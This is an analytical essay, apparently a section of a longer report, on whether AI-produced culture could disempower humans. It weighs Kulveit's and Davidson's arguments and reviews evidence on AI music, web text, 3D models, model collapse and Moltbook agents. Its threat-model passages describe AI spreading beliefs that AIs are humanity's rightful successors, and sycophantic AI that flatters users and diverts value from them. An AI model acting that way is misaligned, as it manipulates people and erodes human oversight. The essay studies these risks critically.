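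Kulveit replies that this treats culture too much like an ordinary market. Economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely creates them, so whoever dominates cultural production can decide what people will want. He cites anonymous accounts on X, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that he thinks influence Elon Musk's views. Davidson answers that humans will own the machines that produce culture, and so will still control what shapes people's preferences.

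Neither reply is conclusive. Human ownership would help audiences only if the owners cared about more than sales, and plenty of people already make a living from material they know is bad for readers. Kulveit's example suggests that wealth gives little protection against other people's ideas. But it does not support his stronger claim that overwhelming production sets people's preferences, because a few anonymous accounts produce only a tiny part of what anyone reads. If their ideas can reach the richest man in the world, a small number of human writers might also influence people despite a much larger volume of machine-made text.

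A commenter on Davidson's notes makes a similar point using the French monarchy. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although his ideas threatened it, because few people could write as wittily and none of the best were on the king's side. Machines could end that scarcity. Suppose that supporters of human influence paid for 1% of the machines that write and their opponents paid for 99%. If both sides' work were about as engaging as anything can be, the larger budget would add little advantage, and readers could pick the side they preferred. The commenter offers this as a hope, and it assumes that readers see both sides. The larger side could prevent that if it controlled the program that ranks what people read. There is a fair amount of evidence about what audiences choose now.

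### Would a culture that can do without people harm them?

The trade-off that keeps some diseases mild applies only to a disease's main host. A virus that circulates among bats and occasionally infects a person can be deadly to people without limiting its own spread. Kulveit argues that the same would be true of ideas that spread mainly between AI systems. Their spread would no longer depend on keeping people alive, so they could be arbitrarily bad for humans and could even promote human extinction.

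One of the first commenters on Kulveit's essay objects that his argument proves too much. Most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa minds to spread, so by Kulveit's reasoning, the commenter says, the world's culture should have evolved to be as incompatible as possible with the survival of the Xhosa. Yet there are between 9.2 and 9.6 million Xhosa, and they are the second-largest ethnic group in South Africa.

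Another reader replied that the reasoning implies indifference, not hostility. If an idea's success does not depend on the Xhosa, nothing favours versions that kill them over versions that help them. The reader also noted that a prophecy that starts among the Xhosa does depend on them, since they are most of the people who might adopt it.

This reply defends a weaker form of the fifth premise. Culture that doesn't need people has no built-in tendency either to serve or to destroy them, but its indifference can still be very dangerous. The colonists who took Xhosa land did not need to hate the Xhosa to want it, and machine culture could similarly crowd people out by competing for land and energy.

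The Xhosa also had advantages that people might lack with machines. They share a biology with the rest of humanity, so a vaccine or a type of maize that spreads because it helps people in London or Lagos will usually help them too. Their labour was valuable to the colonial economy, and they could eventually vote. Medicine and farming that evolved to suit machines would not benefit people in this incidental way. The size of the Xhosa population is therefore good evidence against the idea that culture comes to harm any group it doesn't depend on, but much weaker evidence about a culture whose main hosts are machines that need neither food nor sleep.

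Kulveit does not regard mass self-destruction as the likeliest danger. He is more worried about parasitic ideas that persuade people to pour resources into having AI spread those same ideas. When a reader asked for concrete examples, he listed several, including:

- the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and should receive its resources
- pressure on people to merge with AI in ways that leave them as puppets
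- the conviction that it is wise to plug oneself into a machine that produces constant pleasure
- a culture that gradually restricts people's freedom in order to protect them from harm

Ideas like these would depend on people staying alive and having something to give, at least until the resources had changed hands, so they would do better by flattering people than by killing them. The reader who had asked agreed that many people would probably waste their resources in such ways, but did not consider this a separate kind of catastrophe. People who keep their wealth could also use it far less well than they might.

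Davidson grants part of the fifth premise: the need for productive workers has kept culture within bounds, and those bounds would disappear if machines did all the work. A group that preached human extinction could then prosper without any living members. But he thinks people, as consumers, would still reject such a doctrine because they have strong instincts against dying, and would prefer AI systems that were good for them. Consumers' preferences would indirectly constrain even a culture that existed only among machines, as long as people paid for the machines and could understand the consequences.

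Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about how much depends on alignment, which in this debate means how well an AI system does what humans want. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the argument require either misaligned AI or power concentrated among a few people. Kulveit thinks the problem would remain even if each system did what its developers wanted and handled conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. He has a point, since a companion app can do exactly what its developer wants and still make its users lonelier. But if AI systems gave people truthful advice about their long-term interests, as Davidson hopes, harmful ideas would spread less easily.

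### Would people notice in time?

Societies took years to recognise the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. Kulveit and colleagues call the resistance societies learn in this way "cultural antibodies". They worry that AI could test and refine conspiracy theories or addictive entertainment faster than people could learn to resist them. They argue that speed alone would cause trouble, even if machines aimed only to make things people like.

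People might also not want to resist. Sahoo describes cultural disempowerment as self-concealing. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but a change in their values feels like a change of mind. Kulveit makes the same point about the Xhosa, who in his view would have voted to kill their cattle if asked. He predicts that losing control to AI "will probably feel fine", because people will have developed a culture that explains why it is good.

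This can make the argument impossible to refute, because complaints about machine culture count as evidence of harm and enjoyment of it counts as evidence that it has captured people. Any generation that abandons its grandparents' values would look captured by the same standard, including the generations that turned against slavery. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by noting that one can still study how a culture affects people's welfare, even if it has shaped their preferences. Researchers could look at health, for example, or at whether people stand by their new values after hearing the case against them. But there is no agreed way to tell a bad change of values from a good one.

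Davidson is more optimistic about correction. If some people let AI exploit their weaknesses, they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are doing well. Because the process would be gradual, people could study it as it happened and get AI to help them respond. He contrasts this with a sudden takeover, in which it might be too late to act once the danger was obvious.

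Copying successful people works best when harm comes quickly and falls on only some people. The cattle-killing met both conditions, since a minority of Xhosa refused to kill their herds and everyone could compare the results within a year or so, but by then it was too late to save those who had died. The belief that AIs deserve to inherit the Earth has no early casualties for others to learn from. If everyone adopted it at about the same time, there would also be no unaffected group to copy.

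Davidson tries to construct the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of states. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies put less effort into truthful AI, and some stop offering it on topics that make them look bad. People who hand more to machines get ahead of those who hesitate, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Anyone who warns against this sounds like a political enemy. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own ends.

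He found this story more convincing than he had expected and calls it a coherent threat, but he still considers such a large change unlikely. He notes that radical cultural change often happens as an older generation dies, and he expects people in such a future to live much longer. He also thinks that the heads of governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to coordinate once they saw what was coming. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, despite well-aligned AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He made these estimates quickly, in notes he labels very rough.

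The history of earlier cultural technologies offers some encouragement. Farrell and colleagues point out that print eventually acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and that markets acquired financial regulators and deposit insurance. All of these took sustained effort and repeated revision. But print and markets always needed people, which gave people the time and bargaining power to demand changes, and they might have less of either with AI.

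### The weakest links

The argument depends most on two predictions, which are also its least secure. One is that competition will remove people as the paying audience for culture, as well as its makers. While people still choose among songs, stories and beliefs, and have the money to make their choices count, culture depends on them even if machines produce and distribute all of it. The prediction that people will lose this position relies mainly on a disputed forecast about wages and property, and so far both Sydney and the glue pizza have depended on a human audience.

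The argument also assumes that people will fail to correct a harmful drift. The evidence for this is mixed. Societies have recognised some of the harms of social media, but they did so slowly, and they faced much weaker technology. If people keep their judgement and their money, they might have less influence than they do today once culture no longer needs human hosts, but culture would not necessarily harm them. The argument for a worse outcome depends on people losing their judgement or their money before they realise that it matters.

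## How much culture machines now make, and how much of it people choose

The dependence argument predicts that machines will replace people both as makers of culture and as its audience. By late 2026, machines made about half of the new songs that reached one streaming service and about half of the new articles in one large sample of the web. People played very few of those songs, and search engines ranked few of those articles. It is harder to say how often people rejected machine-made work and how often they never came across it.

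### Songs on Deezer

Deezer, a French streaming service, counts the fully AI-generated songs it receives. When it started counting in January 2025, about 10,000 arrived each day, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. By November 2025, the number had reached 50,000 a day, or 34% of uploads. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. The figure had barely changed by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*.

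Machine-made songs seem to have added to Deezer's uploads without displacing many human ones. If 50,000 machine-made tracks were 34% of the total, Deezer received about 97,000 other tracks a day in November 2025, compared with about 90,000 on a peak day in June 2026.

Deezer's software looks for traces, usually inaudible to people, that music generators leave in the audio. The company estimates that it misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Errors that small would hardly affect the totals, but Deezer sells the software and benefits if people think it is accurate. The software probably works best on tracks from generators that Deezer knows well, such as Suno and Udio. Deezer's totals leave out songs that people made with some help from AI. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that these are harder to detect.

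Fully AI-generated songs accounted for only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer in mid-2026, up from about 0.5% in November 2025. Many of these streams did not come from real listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. Streaming services pay royalties according to how often a song is played, so a fraudster can upload thousands of songs and collect royalties by having software play them.

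When one program composes songs for another to play, the two form almost a closed loop. But people set it up, and they do so to collect royalties funded by human subscribers. Deezer withholds royalties from streams it identifies as fraudulent.

### Genuine plays per song

Deezer's figures allow a rough estimate of how much less attention a machine-made song gets than a human-made one. Suppose that AI tracks make up half of uploads and 1% of streams, and that 85% of those streams are fraudulent. Out of every 10,000 streams:

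- 100 go to AI tracks, of which 15 are genuine.
- 9,200 are genuine overall, since fraud accounts for 8% of the total.
- 9,185 are therefore genuine plays of human tracks.

Because both groups contain the same number of uploads, a human track gets about 612 times as many genuine plays as an AI track (9,185 divided by 15). If AI tracks take 3% of streams instead, they get 45 genuine plays and human tracks get 9,155, so the ratio falls to about 203. The ratios also depend on the fraud rate, for which Deezer gives only a maximum. If 70% of AI streams were fraudulent, the two ratios would be about 306 and 101.

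All of these ratios overstate the gap between new AI songs and new human songs, because they compare new uploads with streams of the whole catalogue, including decades of human favourites. If, to take an illustrative figure, only a quarter of the genuine listening to human music went to songs as recent as the AI ones, ratios of 612 and 203 would shrink to about 153 and 51. A few hits also account for much of what people play, so the average human song is played far more than a typical song by an unknown band.

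The ratios are even weaker evidence of taste, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The company itself attributes their small share of streams to this. A new human song that Deezer never recommended might also struggle to find listeners. So we can't tell from these figures how much attention AI songs would get if Deezer treated them like other songs.

### Articles and web pages

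The claim that machines write half of all new articles comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines. Its first study, described in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), used one detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles. Its update, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, used three detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. On average, the detectors classed 49.9% of the articles from the first quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-generated.

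Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles published before ChatGPT came out and missed, on average, fewer than 2% of the articles that Graphite generated to test it. But detectors may do much worse on real websites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram, one of the three, on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated. Pangram classed only 58 as highly likely to be AI. People may have written or edited some of the others, but the true share of AI articles could well be higher than Graphite's estimate.

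Machines have written much less of the web as a whole, since many pages are older than ChatGPT. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4%. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and used two AI-text detectors. To correct for the detectors' mistakes, they measured how often the detectors wrongly flagged pages from before 2022 and how often they missed AI text in samples of known origin.

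In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026. They used the same archive and one of the same detectors. One likely reason for the difference is that they did not correct for AI text that the detector missed. The two studies also selected pages differently. Language can't explain the difference, because Visokay and colleagues find AI text more often in English than in other languages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, Pew puts the share at 35%, but only 10 to 15% of pages in each sample had a date.

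The studies also seem to conflict on the trend. Graphite finds that AI's share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that AI's share of all pages has risen faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the two years before. If AI's share of new pages were constant and the web grew steadily, its overall share would rise more and more slowly. The extra growth may therefore come from pages other than articles, such as those of shops and small businesses. This would fit Visokay and colleagues' finding that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages on the sites with the fewest important links, which include many small businesses, but on only 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites.

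### What search engines let through

Links are a rough sign of which sites people use, and search results are a better one. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites whose text was mostly machine-written, judging each site from 15 of its pages, which cut the false-alarm rate to 0.12%. Such sites made up 20.9% of those that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, but 13.6% of those that Bing returned for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. Part of this gap reflects growth in machine-written sites between the two dates. Both figures are lower bounds, because the detector often misses text from the newest models.

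Google seems to filter more heavily. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* estimates that AI wrote 14% of the articles that rank in Google Search and 18% of those cited by the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity. If AI had written half of the available articles, a human article would be about six times as likely to rank in Google as an AI one. But Google can choose from many years of human articles that predate ChatGPT, so the advantage for a new human article is probably smaller.

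An article that ranks in search may still have few readers. Graphite did not measure traffic to AI articles, but it suspects that they get less than human-written ones. It also suggests that AI's share of new articles stopped growing because publishers saw that AI articles did badly in search. If so, search ranking has limited how much machine text people publish, without most readers having to choose between machine and human writing.

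The low share of attention that machine-made work receives is therefore weaker evidence of human influence than it might seem. People at Google and Deezer decide what their programs favour, and those decisions can protect human authors. But a company that found machine-made songs cheaper could change its rules to recommend them, and its listeners would then hear more of them even if their tastes had stayed the same.

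### 3D models for sale

People's choices are easier to see at CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models used in games, films and printing, because buyers have to pay. From June 2025 to May 2026, AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads, 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue, according to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026). Relative to the number of uploads, human-made models sold about eight times as often. The sales include older human-made models, so this ratio has the same weakness as the one for songs. On average, buyers paid roughly 40% as much for an AI-generated model as for a human-made one.

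404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* concludes that most people aren't interested in paying for AI-generated 3D models. Human-made models still far outsell them, but AI's share of purchases rose from about 1% to about 3.5% during the year, which the marketplace CGTrader attributes to price. AI's share of uploads grew proportionally less, from 14.8% in one month to 24.1% in the same month a year later.

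In its published summary, CGTrader doesn't explain how it identified AI-generated models or give an error rate. If it relied on sellers to declare them, it would have counted some as human-made. The best ones would be the easiest to pass off as human work, so AI-generated models would look less popular than they are.

Buyers mostly complain about quality. In CGTrader's survey, 20% said they had tried AI-generated models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only after heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well. People who buy models for 3D printing were especially cautious, because a model with a gap in its surface may fail to print. CGTrader has an interest in both human and AI work, because it earns money from human designers' work and has partnered with the Chinese company Tencent to develop AI tools for them.

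Human designers can lose income even when buyers prefer their work. CGTrader reports that demand grew 5.1% over the year while supply grew 18.5% and average prices fell 9.7%. If those are the prices buyers paid, total sales fell by about 5% in value, and sales per listed model by about 20%. Machines account for only part of the extra supply. Still, the figures fit the complaints about sales at CGTrader and a rival marketplace, TurboSquid, in CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026). They also suggest how machine production could discourage people from practising a craft well before most buyers choose machine-made work.

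### When people don't know who made it

Sales and streams depend on how good a work is, how easily people can find it, and how they feel about its maker. An experiment could isolate the effect of people's feelings about the maker by playing the same song to two groups and telling only one that a machine had made it. Any difference in their ratings would come from the label. Comparing human and machine songs without labels would then show which people prefer for the music alone.

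In 2025, the polling company Ipsos ran a blind test for Deezer to see whether 9,000 people in eight countries could tell AI songs from human ones. Each person heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% couldn't tell the difference. That failure rate is surprisingly high, because guessing would succeed more often. Someone who picked the human song at random would be right a third of the time, and someone who guessed separately for each song would get all three right an eighth of the time. The songs may have misled people, or Ipsos may have used a stricter test of success. Either way, the result doesn't show that people liked the AI and human songs equally.

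Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, describes two findings from 2025 that seem to conflict. In a Stanford study, people using an online marketplace with both human and AI art favoured the AI images. In a Pew poll, half of Americans said they liked a painting less after learning that AI had made it. The results are compatible if people like how AI pictures look but dislike the idea of them. However, the poll records only what people say, and they may behave differently when choosing a picture to hang.

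Music listeners also say they object to AI. In a 2026 Deezer/Ipsos survey, 43% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated song without listening to it (Music Week, *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music*, 2026). Listeners seem to care most about whether a person did the main creative work. In the same survey, 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted using AI to produce, mix or master one (Wendel, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 2026).

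Many of the people who object may already be listening to AI songs. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 and found at least one such track in 57% of them. Deezer's users weren't the people surveyed, so the figures don't show how many respondents were wrong.

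A single AI track in a library is also weak evidence that someone likes AI music. If everyone had saved 500 songs, and 0.17% of all saved songs were AI-generated and distributed at random, about 57% of libraries would contain at least one. Most listeners could therefore have some AI music even if humans had made almost everything they saved.

### Will the preference for human makers last?

Dennis Zhang, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, expects people to keep valuing what humans add. He told Rogelberg that as machines take over parts of a product, customers will judge it more by the parts that machines are less likely to make. In his research, he estimates that coding agents had raised the number of new smartphone apps by about 160% by April 2026, compared with two years earlier. Yet the number of apps with more than ten reviews fell. Customers may have wanted a human touch,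 but Zhang also offers the simpler explanation that coding agents let inexperienced people release worse apps. He does not claim his results show cause and effect.

The journalist Ryan Broderick (2026) goes further in *An AI-generated internet is boring actually*. He argues that online posts matter to people because someone chose to share them. He thinks a feed that machines filled for themselves would have no social value, and that people would stop logging on if things got bad enough. He compares this to the way people became cynical when they learned that political campaigns had planted memes and paid for video clips.

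His comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. Broderick admits that he thought real fans had made the 2024 clips, and he became disillusioned only after he learned who had paid for them. People might likewise enjoy a machine-made feed as long as they believed other people had made it.

Broderick also reports that bots produced more web traffic than humans did in 2026. He suspects that this partly reflects how inefficiently AI systems browse, and he cites reporting that shoppers barely used AI agents on Black Friday that year. A bot can load a thousand pages without anyone wanting to read or buy anything, so bot traffic is a poor measure of demand, and its growth may not mean that machines are replacing the human audience.

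The preference for human-made work seems most likely to fade for things people use for a purpose. A game designer who needs a chair for a scene probably cares how the chair looks and whether the file works, and may never learn who made it. Dalia Lasaitė, CGTrader's chief executive, said that buyers tend to prefer human-made models "at least at this point". She told 404 Media that meeting the required standard matters most, not whether a human or an AI made the model. If AI-made models reach that standard and stay cheaper, human designers will probably lose most of this market.

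Music gives people more reason to care about the maker. Lanternier said that listeners replay AI songs they like but feel "much less attachment to AI artists". His company has a stake in human artists, and he gave no figures, but the distinction is plausible. Someone who wants quiet piano music while working may not care who recorded it, whereas a fan follows a singer's career. AI music could therefore take over much of background listening without replacing the musicians people admire.

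Over the past year, the share of people in the Ipsos survey who used AI daily rose by 7 percentage points to 25%, while the share of Americans who considered AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37%. This counts against the idea that people will get used to machine-made music, but one year is too short to tell a lasting preference from a temporary backlash. Attitudes also vary by country. In Brazil, 61% considered AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries surveyed.

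Even a permanent preference for human makers would protect them only if people could tell whose work they were getting. Without reliable labels, a listener who wanted to support human musicians might unknowingly pay for machine-made songs. Chess spectators can see who is playing, but many listeners know musicians only through recordings, and most people in Deezer's blind test couldn't tell whether a human had made the music.

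## What machine production does to cultural variety

The 90,000 machine-made songs that reach Deezer on a busy day could be 90,000 different songs or small variations on a few hundred. This matters because cultural selection can only work on the variants that exist. Culture can become more homogeneous even if each new song is better than the one it replaced. The effect of machines on variety seems to depend heavily on how much people take part.

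### Pictures and captions in a loop

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau built a closed loop from two programs. Stable Diffusion XL turned a sentence into a picture. LLaVA, a language model that can also process images, described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the prompt for the next picture. Each run repeated this 100 times with no human input.

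The researchers wanted the runs to start from very different scenes, so they had a language model write 100 one-sentence scenes, then spent 2,000 steps replacing the least distinctive with more unusual ones. They ran each scene at seven temperature settings, for a total of 700 runs. At higher temperatures, a language model picks less likely words more often, which makes LLaVA's descriptions more random.

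One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious red room. The researchers grouped the 700 final descriptions by similarity and found 12 clusters of what they call "visual elevator music", including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, palatial rooms and country villages.

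Raising the models' temperature, which adds randomness, made little difference to where the runs ended. On a scale where 0 means that two texts have the same meaning, successive descriptions differed by about 0.22 at high temperatures and 0.13 at low ones. But the runs ended about equally far from their starting prompts (0.87 and 0.85), and on largely the same motifs. The runs also converged when the researchers tried 16 pairings of four image generators with four describers. In runs of 1,000 rounds, the loop sometimes stayed on one generic motif for hundreds of rounds before jumping to another, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*.

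The figure of 12 clusters is rough, because the same method found 15 to 20 at individual temperatures, and the full set of pictures can't contain fewer kinds than one of its parts. Some clusters are broad, such as the one that combines landscapes with animals. The paper's claim that "diversity collapses entirely" therefore goes too far, although the runs lost most of the differences between their prompts.

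It's also unclear how much of this is specific to machines. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which each person learns a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. The chain tends to end with a straight rising line, whatever relationship it started with. Hintze's team did not run the picture task with people, so we don't know whether a chain of people drawing and describing pictures would have kept more variety.

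AlphaGo Zero's closed loop rewarded unusual moves that won games, but the image loop didn't reward good pictures, because LLaVA described whatever it received. The image loop had variation and transmission but no selection, and it drifted towards scenes that were probably common in the training data. Hintze told Scimex that he largely blames the data, which reflects what people like to photograph. The experiment is good evidence about machines that copy one another without any test of quality, but weaker evidence about machines that compete for an audience.

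### Training on machine output

Neither program learned anything during the runs, so the experiment did not test what happens when AI trains on its own output, although Fortune (2026) presented it as a clue to that. Training can reduce variety in another way, through sampling error.

Suppose that the tempos of human songs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A program listens to 100 songs, estimates the mean and variance of their tempos, and composes 100 new songs from the curve it has fitted. The next program learns only from those 100, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the 100 tempos from their own mean. Those tempos lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average 99/100 of the true variance. After 100 rounds, the fraction of the original variance that one can expect to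 remain is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The typical chain keeps only about 13% of its variance, less than the average, because a few chains whose variance happens to grow pull the average up. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, but the typical chain still loses almost two-thirds of its variance as chance errors accumulate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a kind of random walk that biased estimates speed up.

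A small supply of new human songs would preserve most of the variance. If 10 of the 100 songs in every round were new human songs drawn from the original distribution, the expected variance would level off at about 95% of its starting value. With 50 human songs, it would level off at about 99%.

Research on large models has followed a similar course, though they are much more complicated than a bell curve. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original data, an effect that became known as model collapse (recounted in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, 2025). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse did not occur if developers added machine data to the human data instead of replacing the human data.

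Later work has complicated both results. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persisted even with a mix of human and machine data, and another which argues that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites evidence that models trained on accumulated data perform worse than models trained on human data alone. Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the point where a model produces the same token (a word or part of one) every time, but a model can get noticeably worse long before that.

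By August 2026 there was more agreement about the extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on machine data, and cites a proof that models need a high enough proportion of human data to stay stable. Developers can avoid the worst case because they still have all the text people wrote before chatbots, but that text includes only the variety of the past. If most new text came from machines, models would also need a way to find the slang, jokes and techniques that people had invented since.

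### Agents that agree on a letter

Populations of machines can also lose variety by settling on shared conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model within each group, play a naming game. In each game, two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see the results of only their own last five games, and nobody told them they belonged to a group.

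Every group nevertheless settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models tested. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. People do much the same in similar experiments. The game rewards agreement, so the loss of variety here is a success, just as it is when all drivers keep to the same side of the road.

More surprisingly, groups developed a preference that their agents didn't start with. In one version, agents running on Llama 3.1 could pick only Q or M. In their first game they chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third game they chose it about 56% of the time, and groups went on to favour it. The bias came from how agents responded to their history. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, agents chose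 Q next only 45% of the time.

A developer who tested a single new agent would have missed this preference. Selection among machines could therefore favour variants that no developer intended and no individual model seemed to prefer. A group of agents could also overturn a convention by always playing the other letter. The group had to make up from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in one experiment with people.

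Critics objected that such behaviour can't be told apart from data leakage, in which models reproduce what they absorbed in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) disputes this. Leakage might explain why the agents agreed, since the naming game is well known, but it less obviously explains a preference for M over Q. A more practical limitation is that each group consisted of copies of one model, from 2024 or earlier, choosing meaningless letters.

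### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. Agents had produced about 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments there by 31 July, according to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026). In its first days, accounts founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. People were heavily involved in what looked like machine culture arising by itself.

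Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure that involvement from the timing of posts. The software that runs most agents wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests a person has intervened. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and 29.9% were unclear. None of six widely reported phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos, began with an account that clearly looked autonomous.

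That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the six originating accounts could be classified by timing, and four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous-looking one about half the time. The results of the main check on the method are also reported inconsistently. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after a 44-hour shutdown, which should have affected the two kinds of account differently, but Li reports in one passage that human-influenced accounts came back first and in another that autonomous ones did.

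Regular timing also doesn't show that an agent's ideas are its own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and topics, so an agent might still promote its owner's interests after months without a new instruction. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records can't establish how much of the early activity humans prompted. Moltbook is therefore a poor example of a closed loop, though it shows what happens when machines read mostly machine-made text.

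Studies of variety on the platform have reached different conclusions. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that the average topic settled quickly in the first weeks, while individual posts remained varied. They also found that agents barely changed in response to votes or to the agents they talked to. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the platform as a whole became slightly more varied over its first 100 days. Of the 42 forums they examined, 12 became significantly more uniform and 8 became significantly less uniform.

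The forums also developed increasingly distinct vocabularies, although long-standing agents did not change how they wrote. The differences arose through selection, with very little learning. Newcomers tended to join forums where their writing already fitted, and the newcomers that fitted best stayed active longest. Posts close to a forum's usual language also got higher scores.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It followed 30,076 agents and found that each agent's output grew less diverse over the weeks, while the agents became slightly more like one another. The platform as a whole could still have become more varied if newcomers brought fresh material. The two studies seem to disagree about whether established agents converge, but they used different samples and measures of similarity, and the convergence Lai and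 colleagues found between agents was small.

Agents still discuss a narrower range of things than people do. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compares agents' discussions on Moltbook with people's discussions on Reddit. On the same broad subjects, people responded to specific personal or cultural situations, while agents often turned the discussion to AI identity or meaning. Using agents built on many different models widened their range, but it remained narrower than the human one.

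One reason may be that the models are so alike. Lai and colleagues cite research that found similar output across more than 70 models and attributed the similarity to training on human ratings. If that is right, people have helped narrow machine culture by rewarding the kind of answer most raters like.

People can also increase cultural variety. Lai and colleagues interviewed the owners of 11 agents and surveyed 53 owners of distinctive agents. Owners of the more varied agents cared more about novelty, supplied material that could lead in several directions, and changed that material when the agent became repetitive. Stepping in more often did not by itself distinguish these owners from others. Communities with more novel agents also had more varied posts from the other agents. But the researchers picked agents that were already unusual and did not change anyone's behaviour, so they can't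 show that the owners' efforts caused the variety.

### People who write with AI

Experiments on people who write with AI, several of which Lai and colleagues review, often find that individual works get better but become more alike. Doshi and Hauser found this pattern when people wrote with a language model, as did Padmakumar and He. When Meincke and colleagues asked people to brainstorm toys, 94% of the AI-assisted designs overlapped in concept, compared with none of the human-only designs. People who used an image generator while developing ideas also came up with fewer ideas, and less original ones.

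Machine help can make individual works better but less varied as a group, because people compare their work with what they would have made alone. Suppose 100 designers each need an idea for a toy, and a chatbot offers all of them the same ten good ones. A designer whose own idea is worse gains by taking one of the ten. If everyone does so, the average toy improves, but the group ends up with at most ten different ideas instead of as many as 100. Each designer has made a reasonable choice, and none of them would notice the loss without seeing the others' work.

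Toy buyers might notice, and a company with an eleventh idea could then do well. This protects variety somewhat in markets where standing out is profitable, but much less in school essays, office memos and scientific methods, where following the usual pattern is often safer.

Machines have also increased variety. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed people AI-generated ideas and found that the group's ideas became more varied, though individuals did not become more creative. Shiiku and colleagues compared networks of people, networks of AI and mixed networks in an experiment with 879 people. The AI-only networks began creatively but lost diversity over time, while the mixed networks ended up the most diverse. On a large art platform, Zhou and colleagues found that a minority of artists who used AI made more novel work than similar artists who did not. Go players also began making more original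 moves after AlphaGo.

How people use the machine's output probably explains much of the difference. The artists who gained explored many possibilities and filtered them, while passive users gained no novelty. In a field experiment with 758 management consultants, those who handed more of the work to AI and edited less got more generic results. It may also matter whether AI is one source among many or the source that everyone consults first. A machine's suggestion adds a variant to a group that already has many, but it can crowd out variants if people see it before they have thought of their own.

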